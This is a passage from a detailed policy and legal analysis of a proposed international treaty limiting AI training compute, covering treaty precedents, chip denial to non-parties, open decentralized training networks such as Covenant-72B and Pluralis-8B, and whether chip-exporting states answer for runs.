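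The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, faced a similar problem, since factories could have moved to countries that hadn't joined. Article 4 therefore required parties to ban imports of the main chemicals from non-parties starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. Parties also had to restrict imports from non-parties of listed products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators.

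The protocol also required the parties to consider banning goods that outsiders had made with the chemicals but that no longer contained any, such as electronics cleaned with them. In 1993 the parties decided that this wasn't feasible. A trained model is much more like the cleaned electronics than the refrigerator. Its parameters don't show which countries' chips produced it or how many FLOP they performed, so a customs officer in A couldn't recognise a prohibited model by examining it.

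Article 4 has an exception that a compute treaty could copy. Parties may trade with a state outside the protocol if a meeting of the parties finds that the state fully complies with the protocol's controls and has submitted data showing this. This is close to the condition suggested above for mixed runs. Under a similar exception, C would have to open its records but would not have to sign the treaty.

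The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts transfers of more dangerous chemicals more tightly. Parties may not transfer chemical weapons to anyone. They may not send the most dangerous listed chemicals to non-parties, and since 2000 the same has applied to a second group that has some industrial uses. For a third group, which industry uses in large quantities, a buyer outside the convention must certify that the purpose is peaceful and that it won't pass the chemicals on. Governments could treat chips similarly, denying large clusters to outsiders but selling them small numbers of chips if they provide a similar certificate.

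Nuclear suppliers ask more of the buyer. Since 1992, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal group of exporting countries, has generally required buyer states without nuclear weapons to accept international inspection of all their nuclear material, not only what the supplier sells. An equivalent rule for compute would require C to open every large cluster to inspection before it could buy more chips. Inspection would reveal C's 0.5 × 10^24 FLOP even if the chips used came from somewhere else.

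### Whether the pressure brought states in

All three regimes have very wide membership. The Montreal Protocol has 198 parties, including every UN member, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has 193. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for international controls on AI chips, counts 191 parties to the NPT. It describes the treaty as a bargain in which states accept limits on weapons in return for peaceful nuclear technology.

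These totals don't show how many states joined because of the restrictions. The Montreal Protocol's trade bans were not the only reason to join it, since a fund set up in 1990 also gave poorer countries money to change their industries. Many members of the other two treaties had no weapons programme to give up. Syria did have one, and it stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention for years despite the transfer bans, then joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes.

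The nuclear record is the least encouraging. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, North Korea left it, and all four acquired nuclear weapons. The suppliers weakened their own condition in 2008 by exempting India, which gained access to civilian nuclear trade without joining the treaty. Pressure of this kind seems to work well on states that want trade more than they want what the agreement forbids. Scher and colleagues themselves caution that precedent can show a measure is feasible without showing that it will be effective.

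### Denying chips to non-parties

Scher and colleagues would deal with a state like C mainly by making sure it has no chips to offer. Under Article I of their draft, only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. C hasn't accepted this article, so it breaks no obligation by keeping its chips, and in practice the article determines which states the parties supply with chips.

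Article VI allows parties to sell AI chips only with the treaty body's authorisation. The body grants this by default for sales between parties and refuses it by default for sales to non-parties. The same default refusal applies to the machines that make chips. Even between parties, a sale of those machines needs the agreement of the whole Executive Council, because a country could join, build factories and then leave.

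Article VII requires parties to accept continuous verification of their large clusters and to switch the chips off if the treaty body can't confirm what the chips are doing. Scher and colleagues present this as an incentive to join, because members can keep using AI chips, while outsiders may not get any. The commentary also mentions barring outsiders from renting chips inside party states as a possible further step.

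Members could plausibly keep advanced chips from states outside the agreement because so few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI processors, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds the machines that print their finest features. MIRI argues in a reply to critics that no outside country could realistically produce state-of-the-art hardware if the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies. It also expects the chips that outsiders already have to wear out or become obsolete.

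That could take years, and the site in C needs only about 240 chips, worth roughly $7.5 million at the prices Scher and colleagues use. They estimate that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, despite American export controls. A few hundred more could easily go unnoticed. According to their appendix on detection, satellites are very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 chips but of little use at 100, where investigators depend more on sales records, black-market monitoring and informants. (The licence terms on chips already abroad might give the exporting state some further control.)

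MIRI would add other incentives. Parties could use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial purposes, and wealthier parties would help poorer ones with technical advice and costs. Parties would also ban imports of AI services developed in non-party countries, so that firms in those countries couldn't undercut firms that paid for compliance. The ban would partly address the gap concerning models already trained in C, although a copied file is much harder to stop at a border than a commercial service.

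A similar proposal, the "Secure Chips Agreement" described in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), ties supply to inspection more explicitly. Its parties would not export large quantities of the best chips to states that an international agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. If a country later complied, the parties could reconsider. This gives C a clearer way to regain access to chips than a general presumption of refusal does, and it resembles the exception in the Montreal Protocol.

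### The arrangement for Taiwan

A rule that gives chips only to parties could exclude Taiwan, where most of them are made. Taiwan probably couldn't sign a treaty led by China, which claims it as Chinese territory, and most governments don't recognise it as a state. Yet the controls on production would fail without the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

Scher and colleagues suggest following the nuclear precedent for Taiwan, which isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but has declared that it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Under a similar arrangement for AI, Taiwan would declare itself bound by the compute agreement's principles and accept routine inspections and inspections of suspected sites.

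The draft's articles would need a clause to make this work. Article VI presumes refusal for sales to any entity outside a party state. If Taiwan counts as outside, this would cut TSMC off from the machines it needs. If Taiwan counts as inside, it is because it belongs to China, a reading Taiwan would be unlikely to accept. The new clause would avoid both results by treating a "participating jurisdiction" like a party for chip sales, inspections and the counting of FLOP.

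Such a clause could be useful beyond Taiwan. If C objected to the treaty's politics but not its limits, it could accept inspections and the ceiling in writing, as Article 35 of the Vienna Convention permits. Its 0.5 × 10^24 FLOP would then be as visible to inspectors as A's 0.8 × 10^24.

### Protective actions

If denial fails, Article XII allows parties to use force. A party may take necessary and proportionate "Protective Actions" where there is credible evidence that any state, whether or not it is a party, is working towards superintelligence or is about to. These include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizing chips and military strikes on hardware. Parties should normally try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and the Security Council first.

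This article could expose C's data centre to attack even though C is only renting out chips, because the draft presumes that unauthorised development above the limits, such as a run of 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, aims at superintelligence. An attack would be hard to justify as necessary in the example, because D can order its own company to stop. The article matters more in the last row of the table, where both the developer and the chips are in C and no party has authority over either.

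Sovereignty is the most obvious objection. A party that refuses to sell chips to C is exercising its own sovereignty, but bombing a data centre in C would be a use of force against another state, which the UN Charter forbids except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Article XII relies on self-defence, on the grounds that the speed and scale of the threat may require pre-emptive action. But the Charter refers to self-defence against an armed attack, and a training run isn't one. Governments have long disagreed about whether a state may strike first even when an armed attack is imminent.

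The parties can't settle that question for C by agreement among themselves. In the same article, they promise not to retaliate against one another's protective actions or treat them as aggression, but C and any allies it has outside the treaty have made no such promise.

Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so a halt that covers only member states won't hold. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If America and China halted together without enforcement elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. This argument depends on their view of the danger. Many models trained with 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP have so far been ordinary software, and a government that thinks the same of a new one will see enforcement only as a threat to bomb its data centres.

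C could also object that it had no say in the rules and would have very little if it joined. The United States and China, as the Executive Council's first members, can amend the treaty by agreement between them. Other parties may suggest changes, but the Council needn't adopt them. The proposal defends this arrangement on the grounds that it reflects where power over AI already lies and allows quick decisions. It also leaves membership of the Council open to negotiation, invites all parties to a review conference every three years, and charges the regular budget to Council members alone. This shares the cost fairly but still leaves the decisions to the Council. Adding a few elected seats, as on the IAEA's board, would answer the objection better.

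On escalation, the authors argue that stating the threat openly makes deterrence clearer and lets the treaty restrain what states might do anyway. A party that acts must publish its targets and the conditions for stopping, and must stop once the threat has ended. It may not annex territory or use the action to change a government. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards, but this safeguard is weaker than it appears because the United States and China, the states most able to carry out a strike, could each block a finding against themselves.

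Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. These precedents are better evidence that governments take coercive measures than that such measures work, and Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions failed to stop North Korea. MIRI also acknowledges the danger that parties that doubt they can stop an outside project may abandon the agreement and join the race.

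Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects the same pressure to lead to legal arguments for withdrawal. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention lets a state leave a treaty, under strict conditions, after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. Finke thinks a likely example of such a change would be a non-signatory gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the signatories.

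He recommends letting parties withdraw at four months' notice, instead of the 12 months that Scher and colleagues propose, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. His calculation assumes a limit near the size of today's largest runs. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, C wouldn't need to build anything, because the 240 chips it already has would reach that limit in four months.

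## Open networks with no central operator

In the example run, a known company in State D directs the work at three sites. In a permissionless network, anyone may join a training run with their own hardware without an operator's approval, so the chips can belong to hundreds of people in many countries. The two best-documented runs, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B, each had a company making the important decisions, although supporters sometimes call such networks leaderless. If a run really had no leader, State D would have no developer to supervise.

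### How Covenant-72B accepted work from strangers

Covenant-72B, the largest of the internet runs described earlier, used a system called Gauntlet to decide whose work to accept and pay for. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, had introduced Gauntlet by training a much smaller model of 1.2 billion parameters. The system relies on a validator, a participant that scores the others' work. A round of Covenant-72B went like this:

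1. Each participant downloaded the text assigned to it and trained its copy of the model for 30 steps.
2. It uploaded its compressed update to online storage that the rest of the network could read.
3. The validator ran quick checks on every participant, such as whether its copy still matched the main model.
4. For a sample of participants, the validator measured the model's error on a little text before and after applying their update. A bigger fall in the error earned a higher score.
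5. The validator compared the improvement on the participant's assigned text with the improvement on other text. A participant lost points if its update helped more with the other text, since that suggested it hadn't done its own work.
6. The validator chose up to 20 of the best updates and published the list. Every participant then merged them into its own copy.

The network pays participants in tokens, the currency of a blockchain called Bittensor. In the 2025 version, the payment rule subtracts the lowest score from everyone's score, squares the results and divides the reward in proportion to the squares. Scores of 1, 2 and 4 become 0, 1 and 9, so the three participants receive nothing, 10% and 90% of the reward. This encourages people to pool their chips in one strong entry instead of registering many weak ones.

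Participants may change their own software, but they lose income if their copy of the model drifts from the validator's. The validator therefore has a good deal of control over participants, though it cannot give them orders. Bittensor allows several validators, and each must put up a stake, meaning tokens it can lose for dishonest or faulty work. In the 2025 design, the validator with the largest stake chose the list of accepted participants and supplied the official copies of the model. Lidin and colleagues wrote that later versions could spread these jobs more widely.

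The Covenant AI team also steered the training, as any developer does. Lidin and colleagues report that they lengthened the schedule because fewer participants had joined than they needed, reduced the effect of each merged update when progress stalled, and switched to higher-quality text near the end.

The protocol even makes the run's size fairly easy to follow. At the standard settings, a participant processed about 11.8 million tokens per round, which gives

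6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.18 × 10^7) ≈ 5.1 × 10^18 FLOP

A validator could therefore estimate the run's total compute by counting accepted updates. The run would reach the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP after about 196,000 accepted updates, which would take about 170 days at its average of 16.9 per round. The count leaves out rejected work and doesn't show which countries the chips were in.

### Pluralis-8B

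The company Pluralis Research trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens between 14 May and 23 June 2026. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, report that 330 contributor machines took part, with about 60 connected at a time. The 330 machines belonged to 176 operators, and most used consumer or professional graphics cards instead of data-centre chips.

A card like this can't hold the whole model, so Pluralis divided the model into seven consecutive stages and gave each machine one of them. Text enters at the first stage, the intermediate results pass through the others in order, and the corrections travel back in reverse order. Separate programs carry the results between stages but hold no parameters.

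No contributor therefore had the full weights (the model's parameters). Pluralis itself evidently had all the pieces, even if no single machine did. The company ran every machine in the first and last stages and four in each of the five stages between, and its machines regularly saved copies to cloud storage. This makes it hard to accept Avraham and colleagues' claim that no single party ever possesses the full weights.

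Miotti's ban covers possessing a system above the ceiling. If a network that split its model this way exceeded the ceiling, a state whose residents held only middle stages of the model could argue that no prohibited system was on its territory.

The usual rule of thumb gives the run's compute:

6 × (8.6 × 10^9) × (5.0 × 10^11) ≈ 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP

Avraham and colleagues measured 3.08 × 10^22 FLOP. Some of the difference may come from repeated work, because machines redid part of each calculation to save memory. By either figure, the run used roughly three times Scher and colleagues' monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP, but only about 3% of their ceiling. Even if the contributors had done all the work, the average machine would have performed less than 10^20 FLOP.

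Pluralis controlled who could join the run, though it calls the run permissionless and admitted many people it didn't know. Its Authorizer program checked each machine's hardware, connection and software, assigned the machine a stage and gave it a temporary credential. Other machines refused connections without a credential, so Pluralis could expel a participant by not renewing theirs. Requests to join came from 612 internet addresses, of which 208 got in. Most refusals came because the run was full.

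Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized", although they hope to build a protocol that needs no central coordination. Pluralis ran the first and last stages on its own machines, and all the text had to pass through them, so it could have ended the run by switching those machines off. The two stages had about 30% of the run's total computing capacity.

### Who conducts an open run

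The draft by Scher and colleagues depends on who "conducts" a run, and an open network has several candidates.

| Candidate | What it knows | What it controls | State best placed to regulate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software authors | How the system works, but perhaps not who uses it | New versions, but not copies that others already run | Where they live or work |
| Launching company | The model's size and the planned tokens, and so the total | The data, the settings and often admission | Where it is incorporated or runs its servers |
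| Token holders | Mostly what is public | Little, unless they hold a large stake | Where they live, often many states |
| Validators | The scores and the progress of the run | Which updates enter the model and who gets paid | Where the operator or its servers are |
| Contributors | Their own work and the published plan | Their own machines | Where the chips are |

In both documented runs, the launching company is the party that most plausibly conducted the training. It chose the model's size and the training data, so it could calculate the total compute before anyone joined. A validator in another country is the next most plausible, because it can stop merging updates. A contributor who supplies one graphics card has no influence over the size of the run, and treating each contributor as conducting a separate run would put all of them below the monitoring threshold.

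Token ownership doesn't reliably show who controls a network. Covenant AI later left Bittensor, and its founder, Sam Dare, accused the network's co-founder Jacob Steeves of having far more control than its public image suggests, according to BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor*. (Dare and Steeves both co-wrote the 2025 Gauntlet paper.) Covenant AI also claimed its projects had lost their token payments. BTC-ECHO notes that nobody had independently confirmed the allegations. If Dare is right, a regulator who dealt only with the company training the model would miss someone able to cut off its funding.

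### What the Tornado Cash cases decided

Software authors are a harder case because they may have no control over their code once other people are running it. Courts in the United States and the Netherlands have faced this problem with Tornado Cash, a program that pools cryptocurrency from many users so that outsiders can't easily trace payments. Its developers launched it in 2019 and in 2020 gave up the power to change its core smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on a blockchain.

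The US Treasury imposed sanctions on the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash in August 2022. It said the service had laundered more than $7 billion, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. Several users sued, and a federal appeals court ruled for them in Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury (2024). The law allowed the Treasury to block property, but the court held that smart contracts nobody could own or change were not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

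The developers had less success in court. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. It rejected his defence that the software ran by itself, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury found Roman Storm guilty of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions.

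These cases suggest that a government can prosecute people who build and operate a network, even when it has limited power over the code. They give weaker support for punishing someone who only publishes training software. Covenant AI and Pluralis did much more than publish software, because they launched particular runs and kept adjusting or managing them.

A compute treaty could draw a similar line by defining a run's conductor as anyone who sets its size, controls who may take part, or decides which updates enter the model. Publishing a new training method would not make a researcher the conductor of every run that used it.

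### Whether no state is responsible

A government might argue that no state is responsible when an open network exceeds the ceiling, because the network belongs to nobody. The Tornado Cash cases show that a state can act against the people behind such a network, which matters because a state's duty of due diligence depends partly on what it is able to do. But the cases concern the liability of individuals under national law, so they don't settle whether a state is responsible.

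The government would mostly be right about attribution, because contributors are usually private people who join for tokens or out of interest, without instructions from a state. If a government laboratory joined, its contribution would be an act of its state, but the other contributions wouldn't be. A private launching company's conduct generally isn't attributable to its home state either.

The answer is different under due diligence. Suppose the developer in D carries out the example run over an open network, with the same model, the same text and the same amount of work in each country. A's 390 chips might be in about 50 buildings, with eight in each. A would have no single operator to ask for billing records, and it could reasonably fail to notice the run. Once another party told A about the run, A would have to take reasonable steps against the participants it could identify.

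D's position would hardly change, because it could still make its company declare the run's size before launch. D could not easily claim not to know about a run that was openly recruiting participants. Pluralis, for example, published a live dashboard showing its run's progress and the locations of the machines.

The declaration would have to cover the plan as well as the result. Pluralis stopped at 500 billion tokens, but its training schedule allowed for about 1.3 trillion, which would have taken 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP. On-site approval would also need to change, because inspectors can't visit 330 machines. They could examine the company's plan, admission records and monitoring data instead.

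D's duty is most useful before the launch. An order to a company like Pluralis could end a run at any time, but participants in a network like Covenant-72B's might continue if someone supplied another validator. If D never checked the plan, its later loss of control would not excuse that failure.

The claim that no state is responsible would be stronger if a network had no identifiable company behind it, its validators were in many countries and no one could stop it. Kryś and colleagues found in mid-2025 that no training protocol was fully decentralised, though some developers were aiming for this. The remaining duties for such a network would fall on the states of its validators and contributors, and each state might know very little.

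The sponsorship rule suggested earlier would narrow this gap, because parties could forbid their residents from joining a large run without a state sponsor. A would then need to know only that the run was large enough to need a sponsor and had none, not whether it would exceed the ceiling.

### The case for open networks

Open networks could let universities, small companies and individuals help build models that they could never afford alone. Kryś and colleagues see this as a possible counterweight to the economic and political power of the largest AI companies. People could also train on private data without sending it to a central developer, which might help countries cooperate while keeping their data at home. These are good reasons not to treat every open run as an attempt to evade the compute limit.

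How widely a network spreads control depends on its rules. Covenant AI released its model for anyone to use, but in both networks a company or a leading validator kept most control over training.

These networks are also far behind the frontier. Epoch AI calculated in December 2025 that they would need about five and a half years to catch up, even if they kept growing at their recent rate. Pluralis-8B processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing capacity as a comparable data-centre run. Epoch AI says that splitting training among 10,000 participants might require six times as much compute for the same performance, although this extrapolates from much smaller experiments.

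Epoch AI uses Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, to estimate how much computing power the public might contribute. Folding@home would have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP if it had run at its peak speed for 100 days. Kryś and colleagues caution that protein simulation is very different from AI training, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of scale.

That total would be well below that of today's largest runs but twenty times the proposed ceiling. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would also remove most of the big companies' lead in compute per run, since Covenant-72B's training already used almost half that much compute.

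## Whether the state that exported the chips answers for the run

State E licensed the export of all the chips used in the example run, about 970, but neither trained nor hosted any part of it. E's export conditions still applied after the chips reached A, B and C. An accuser could therefore claim that E kept enough control over the chips to share responsibility for the run. The United States is the closest real counterpart to E, because its export rules still apply when advanced AI chips pass from one foreign owner to another.

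### What the licences require

The most detailed conditions concern sales to China. They are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the US Commerce Department agency that licenses exports. Since 15 January 2026 the agency has considered sales of Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, and of comparable or weaker chips case by case. Before that, it presumed refusal. Among other things, an exporter must certify or supply evidence that:

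- nobody will use the chips for military, military-intelligence or weapons purposes, on site or remotely;
- the buyer checks its customers, and the application lists any remote users from China and seven other places;
- the buyer has physical security, which the exporter must describe;
- an independent American laboratory will test a sample from each shipment;
- the total computing power of that type of chip sent to China is at most half of what American customers have received;
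- a buyer that rents out the chips will not pass on model weights trained on them to anyone missing from the application, unless the agency agrees.

The limit of one half applies to the chips' rated performance, so a chip counts the same whether it trains models all year or is never used. None of these conditions limits the size of a training run.

Before November 2026, exports of advanced chips to about 40 countries needed a licence, as did exports anywhere to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and certain other countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, extended the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exports to those five countries don't need a licence if the recipient or its parent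 company is headquartered in the United States, but WilmerHale points out that the supplier must then send the Bureau detailed monthly reports on the products. Following an executive order, the rule uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, not the superintelligence of the draft treaties.

The rule that now requires exporters to ask foreign data centres about their customers also treats a change of use as a new transfer. If a data centre in Malaysia starts providing Chinese companies with more computing power than the threshold, its owner or operator needs an American licence, even if someone else imported the chips years ago. Exporters that ship chips without a licence must warn the recipients about this, according to National Law Review. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a data centre whose non-Chinese customer trains a model for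 a Chinese company.

### How the rules changed

The Biden administration's "diffusion rule" of January 2025 would have gone further. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) says it would have required a licence for every export of advanced chips, with an exemption for 18 allies and partners. Exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models would also have needed a licence. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the system to wartime rationing, because dozens of countries in a middle tier would each have had a cap on their total computing power. The basic cap was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. Companies could have applied for a trusted status to build beyond the cap, but those with the widest approval would have had to keep at least 75% of their advanced chips in the United States and certain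 allied countries.

In May 2025, just before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce it. Older licence requirements for China and most of the Middle East stayed in place, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warned exporters that they might need a licence to supply a cloud company if they knew that it would train models for Chinese customers and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The same applied when chips already abroad were switched to such training. Foreign companies that did this training could be put on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, even if they had broken no rule. In separate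 guidance, the Bureau treated it as a warning sign if a cloud company couldn't affirm that none of its users were headquartered in China.

The United States negotiated with Gulf states one at a time. In May 2025, it and the United Arab Emirates announced a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. That November, the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Even if each chip ran only at the speed of the slower H100, 35,000 of them would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 20 hours. Holland & Knight report that exports to the Emirates still need a licence under the November 2026 rule, unless the transaction involves only certain pre-approved organisations.

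The table shows where each measure stood at the start of December 2026.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Diffusion rule (January 2025) | The government never enforced it and formally withdrew it on 19 November 2026 |
| Policy statement on training (May 2025) | Guidance on how older controls apply; the November 2026 rule covers much of the same ground |
| Rule on sales to China (January 2026) | Took effect on 15 January; the summary of the November rule lists no change to it |
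| Remote access rule (November 2026) | In force as an interim rule, open to comments until 19 January 2027 |
| Rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies (September 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Not law; it lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027 |

The suspension of the affiliates rule comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The last row also matters for the November rule, because WilmerHale doubts that the agency has authority for everything in that rule without the bill. If a court agreed, the United States would lose some of the control that a claim against an exporting state would depend on.

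### Forbidding a use and directing the work

The accuser might argue that E had so much say over the chips that it carried out part of the run itself. On this view, E decided who could have the chips, set limits on their use, received reports about them, and could have stopped the run by threatening to cut off the buyers.

E's right to forbid certain uses of the chips doesn't by itself make E answerable for the run. International law treats private conduct as a state's own act if the state instructs, directs or controls it. A licence that bans military use leaves the buyer free to train a weather model, run a chatbot or leave the chips idle. E didn't choose the model's 33.3 billion parameters or the 10 trillion training tokens, which together put the run over the ceiling. If a power to forbid were enough, governments would answer for the conduct of every business that needs a permit.

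A condition can amount to direction if it requires particular work. Suppose E licenses the shipment to B only if the developer trains this model for E's defence ministry. The developer would then be acting on E's instructions, and the run would be E's act wherever the chips were.

The case is harder if the licence application describes the whole run, including its total of 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and E approves it. E still hasn't ordered the training, but granting the licence is E's own conduct. It could breach a promise not to permit prohibited runs by any entity within E's jurisdiction, like the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

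E would reply that a data centre in A is outside its jurisdiction. A tribunal might accept this, because authority to license chips doesn't include authority to enter a building in A. But the reply would be hard to defend if E's export rules claim authority over anyone who holds its chips, as the American rule does, especially if E had used that authority to refuse another customer. A treaty could avoid the argument by forbidding parties to license chips for a run they know will exceed the ceiling.

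### What E knows about the run

E doesn't know about the run just because it has a right to ask for information or receives a report on something else. If E receives a list of chips, it learns how much training is possible. A's 390 chips could perform about 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, but the list wouldn't show that they had performed 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP for one developer, or that sites in B and C were training the same model.

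Export law also uses "knowledge" in a broader sense. According to Holland & Knight, a data centre's refusal to answer creates a presumption under the November rule that the exporter knows of a prohibited use. That presumption puts the exporting company at risk. But the rule on assisting another state's breach would require the company's government to have known, and the presumption doesn't establish that.

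E could still learn about the run more easily than A or B, because it may have licensed the chips at all three sites, including the one in C, where no party can send inspectors. If E adopted the American rule on linked data centres for all customers, licence applicants would have to disclose that the sites were linked. E and the developer's home state, D, might then be the only governments that could see the whole run.

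Timing would also be a problem for a claim that E assisted a breach. E shipped the chips before the run, perhaps years earlier, and couldn't have known about a plan that didn't yet exist. Its failure to act later wouldn't count as assistance, which requires a positive act. If E learned of the plan and then approved a change of use or sent replacement chips, that would be a new, knowing act. Even so, the rule on assistance wouldn't apply unless D or another state was itself in breach.

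### Whether E could have stopped it

The accuser has a stronger case under due diligence, because that duty depends on what a state can do. E has the most power before the chips leave, when it can refuse the licence, limit the number of chips or require the buyer to declare large training runs.

Once the chips are in A, E can withdraw its permission but can't switch them off. It can fine companies with assets in E, blacklist the data centre and refuse to sell it more chips. The American agency also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing. These are serious threats to a business that needs new hardware every few years, but a developer two weeks from the end of a run might accept the penalties. Under the November rule, data centres that already served Chinese companies had 90 days to obtain a licence, which is longer than the roughly 60 days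 the example run takes.

So E would have done enough if it had checked the buyers, asked about large runs and acted promptly on what it learned. If E received the developer's full plan on day 20 and told no one, it would probably breach the draft's duty to report prohibited runs. If the agreement also required E to use its influence over the buyers, E might breach that duty too. Neither breach would make the training E's act.

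E's clearest exposure is for the chip sale rather than the run. C is outside the agreement, and under the draft by Scher and colleagues, parties refuse chip sales to non-parties by default. If E licensed the sale of the 240 or so chips in C after the agreement took effect, without the treaty body's authorisation, it broke that rule on the day of the sale, even if the chips were never used for training. If the sale came before the agreement took effect, the rule on new sales wouldn't apply.

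### How Australia keeps track of its uranium

For decades, nuclear suppliers have kept some control over the goods they export. Australia sells uranium only under a nuclear cooperation agreement with the customer. The uranium is classed as "Australian-obligated nuclear material", and Australia's conditions apply to it through enrichment, use in a reactor and storage. The customer may use it only for peaceful purposes and must keep it under international inspection. The customer also needs Australia's consent to transfer the material to another country, enrich it to 20% uranium-235 or more, or reprocess the used fuel to extract plutonium. Australia has given some customers advance consent to reprocess under agreed programmes.

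Nobody can tell Australian uranium atoms from others, so the accounts track quantities. If a plant mixes 30 tonnes of Australian-obligated uranium with 70 tonnes of other uranium and ships out 10 tonnes of the mixture, 3 tonnes of the shipment count as Australian-obligated. Plutonium that forms in a reactor counts as Australian-obligated in the same proportion as the fuel that produced it, so a customer can't escape the conditions by using the uranium.

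The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO) tracks these exports as one of its main tasks. The country that holds the material keeps the accounts and reports to Australia once a year. ASNO's *Output 1.3* explains that Australia does the same for its partners, because it holds material that carries their conditions. One batch can carry obligations to several suppliers, but a supplier may attach none if it thinks international inspections are enough.

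The reports aren't public. *Australian Safeguards and Non Proliferation Office*, a critical profile, quotes the office as saying that its counterparts treat the quantities in each country as confidential. A compute treaty that copied this arrangement would need a clause requiring E to share what it received, or the treaty body might never see it.

These agreements place the duties on the customer. If the customer reprocesses fuel without consent, then the customer, rather than Australia, has broken its promise, and Australia can object or suspend supplies.

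India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use and that ran with heavy water from the United States. India called the explosion peaceful, but Canada rejected that and suspended nuclear cooperation. The two governments argued over whether India had kept its word. The explosion was still India's act, even though Canada had supplied the reactor and obtained India's promise to use it peacefully.

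### What carries over to chips

A data centre is more like a reactor, which stays in one place and makes a product, than like uranium, which moves from country to country and changes as it goes. American nuclear cooperation agreements also apply their conditions to material produced in reactors that the United States supplied.

The January 2026 rule on sales to China applies a similar idea to AI. The buyer may not pass on the weights of a model trained on the chips to an undisclosed user without American permission, so the supplier's condition applies to the product, much as it does with plutonium. But a company can copy weights and still have the original, so no yearly report would show a loss. The withdrawn diffusion rule would have separately controlled some models' weights. Morrison Foerster confirms that the November rule removed that category, so the condition in the China rule is a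 promise by particular buyers, not a general control on models.

Nuclear accounting can treat 3 tonnes of a mixture as Australia's, but no part of a trained model can be assigned to one exporter in this way. If half of A's chips came from E and half from State F, every parameter would depend on work by both groups of chips. Giving each exporter a veto over the whole model would follow the nuclear practice of letting several suppliers hold rights over the same material, but it would also let F block the use of a model when its chips had done 20% of the work.

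The user of exported chips is also harder to track than the user of an exported reactor. A reactor's operator usually needs months to change its fuel and purpose, while a data centre can change customers overnight without moving any chips. Conditions that apply only when chips change hands would miss this. The American rule treats a change of use as a transfer, which is its most useful feature for a compute treaty, although a treaty would have to apply it to large runs by anyone, not just to customers from certain countries. Annual reports would be too slow, because a 60-day run could start and finish between two of them.

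### Counting by the origin of the chips

Counting a run is still separate from assigning responsibility for it, so a treaty could count the run against the exporting state's allowance without implying that the state did anything wrong. Under an origin rule, each exporting party would count the FLOP its chips performed, wherever they were. In the example, E would count the full 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, including the 0.5 × 10^24 performed in C, which the host rule leaves out. The count would stay the same if the developer or the chips moved to another country.

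The rule would suit D, A and B, none of which would use any allowance, but it would be very hard on E. An H100 in constant use at the training speed used earlier performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP a year, so an allowance of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would cover about 400 such chips worldwide. A country that had exported hundreds of thousands would exceed its allowance because of work that foreigners did for other foreigners.

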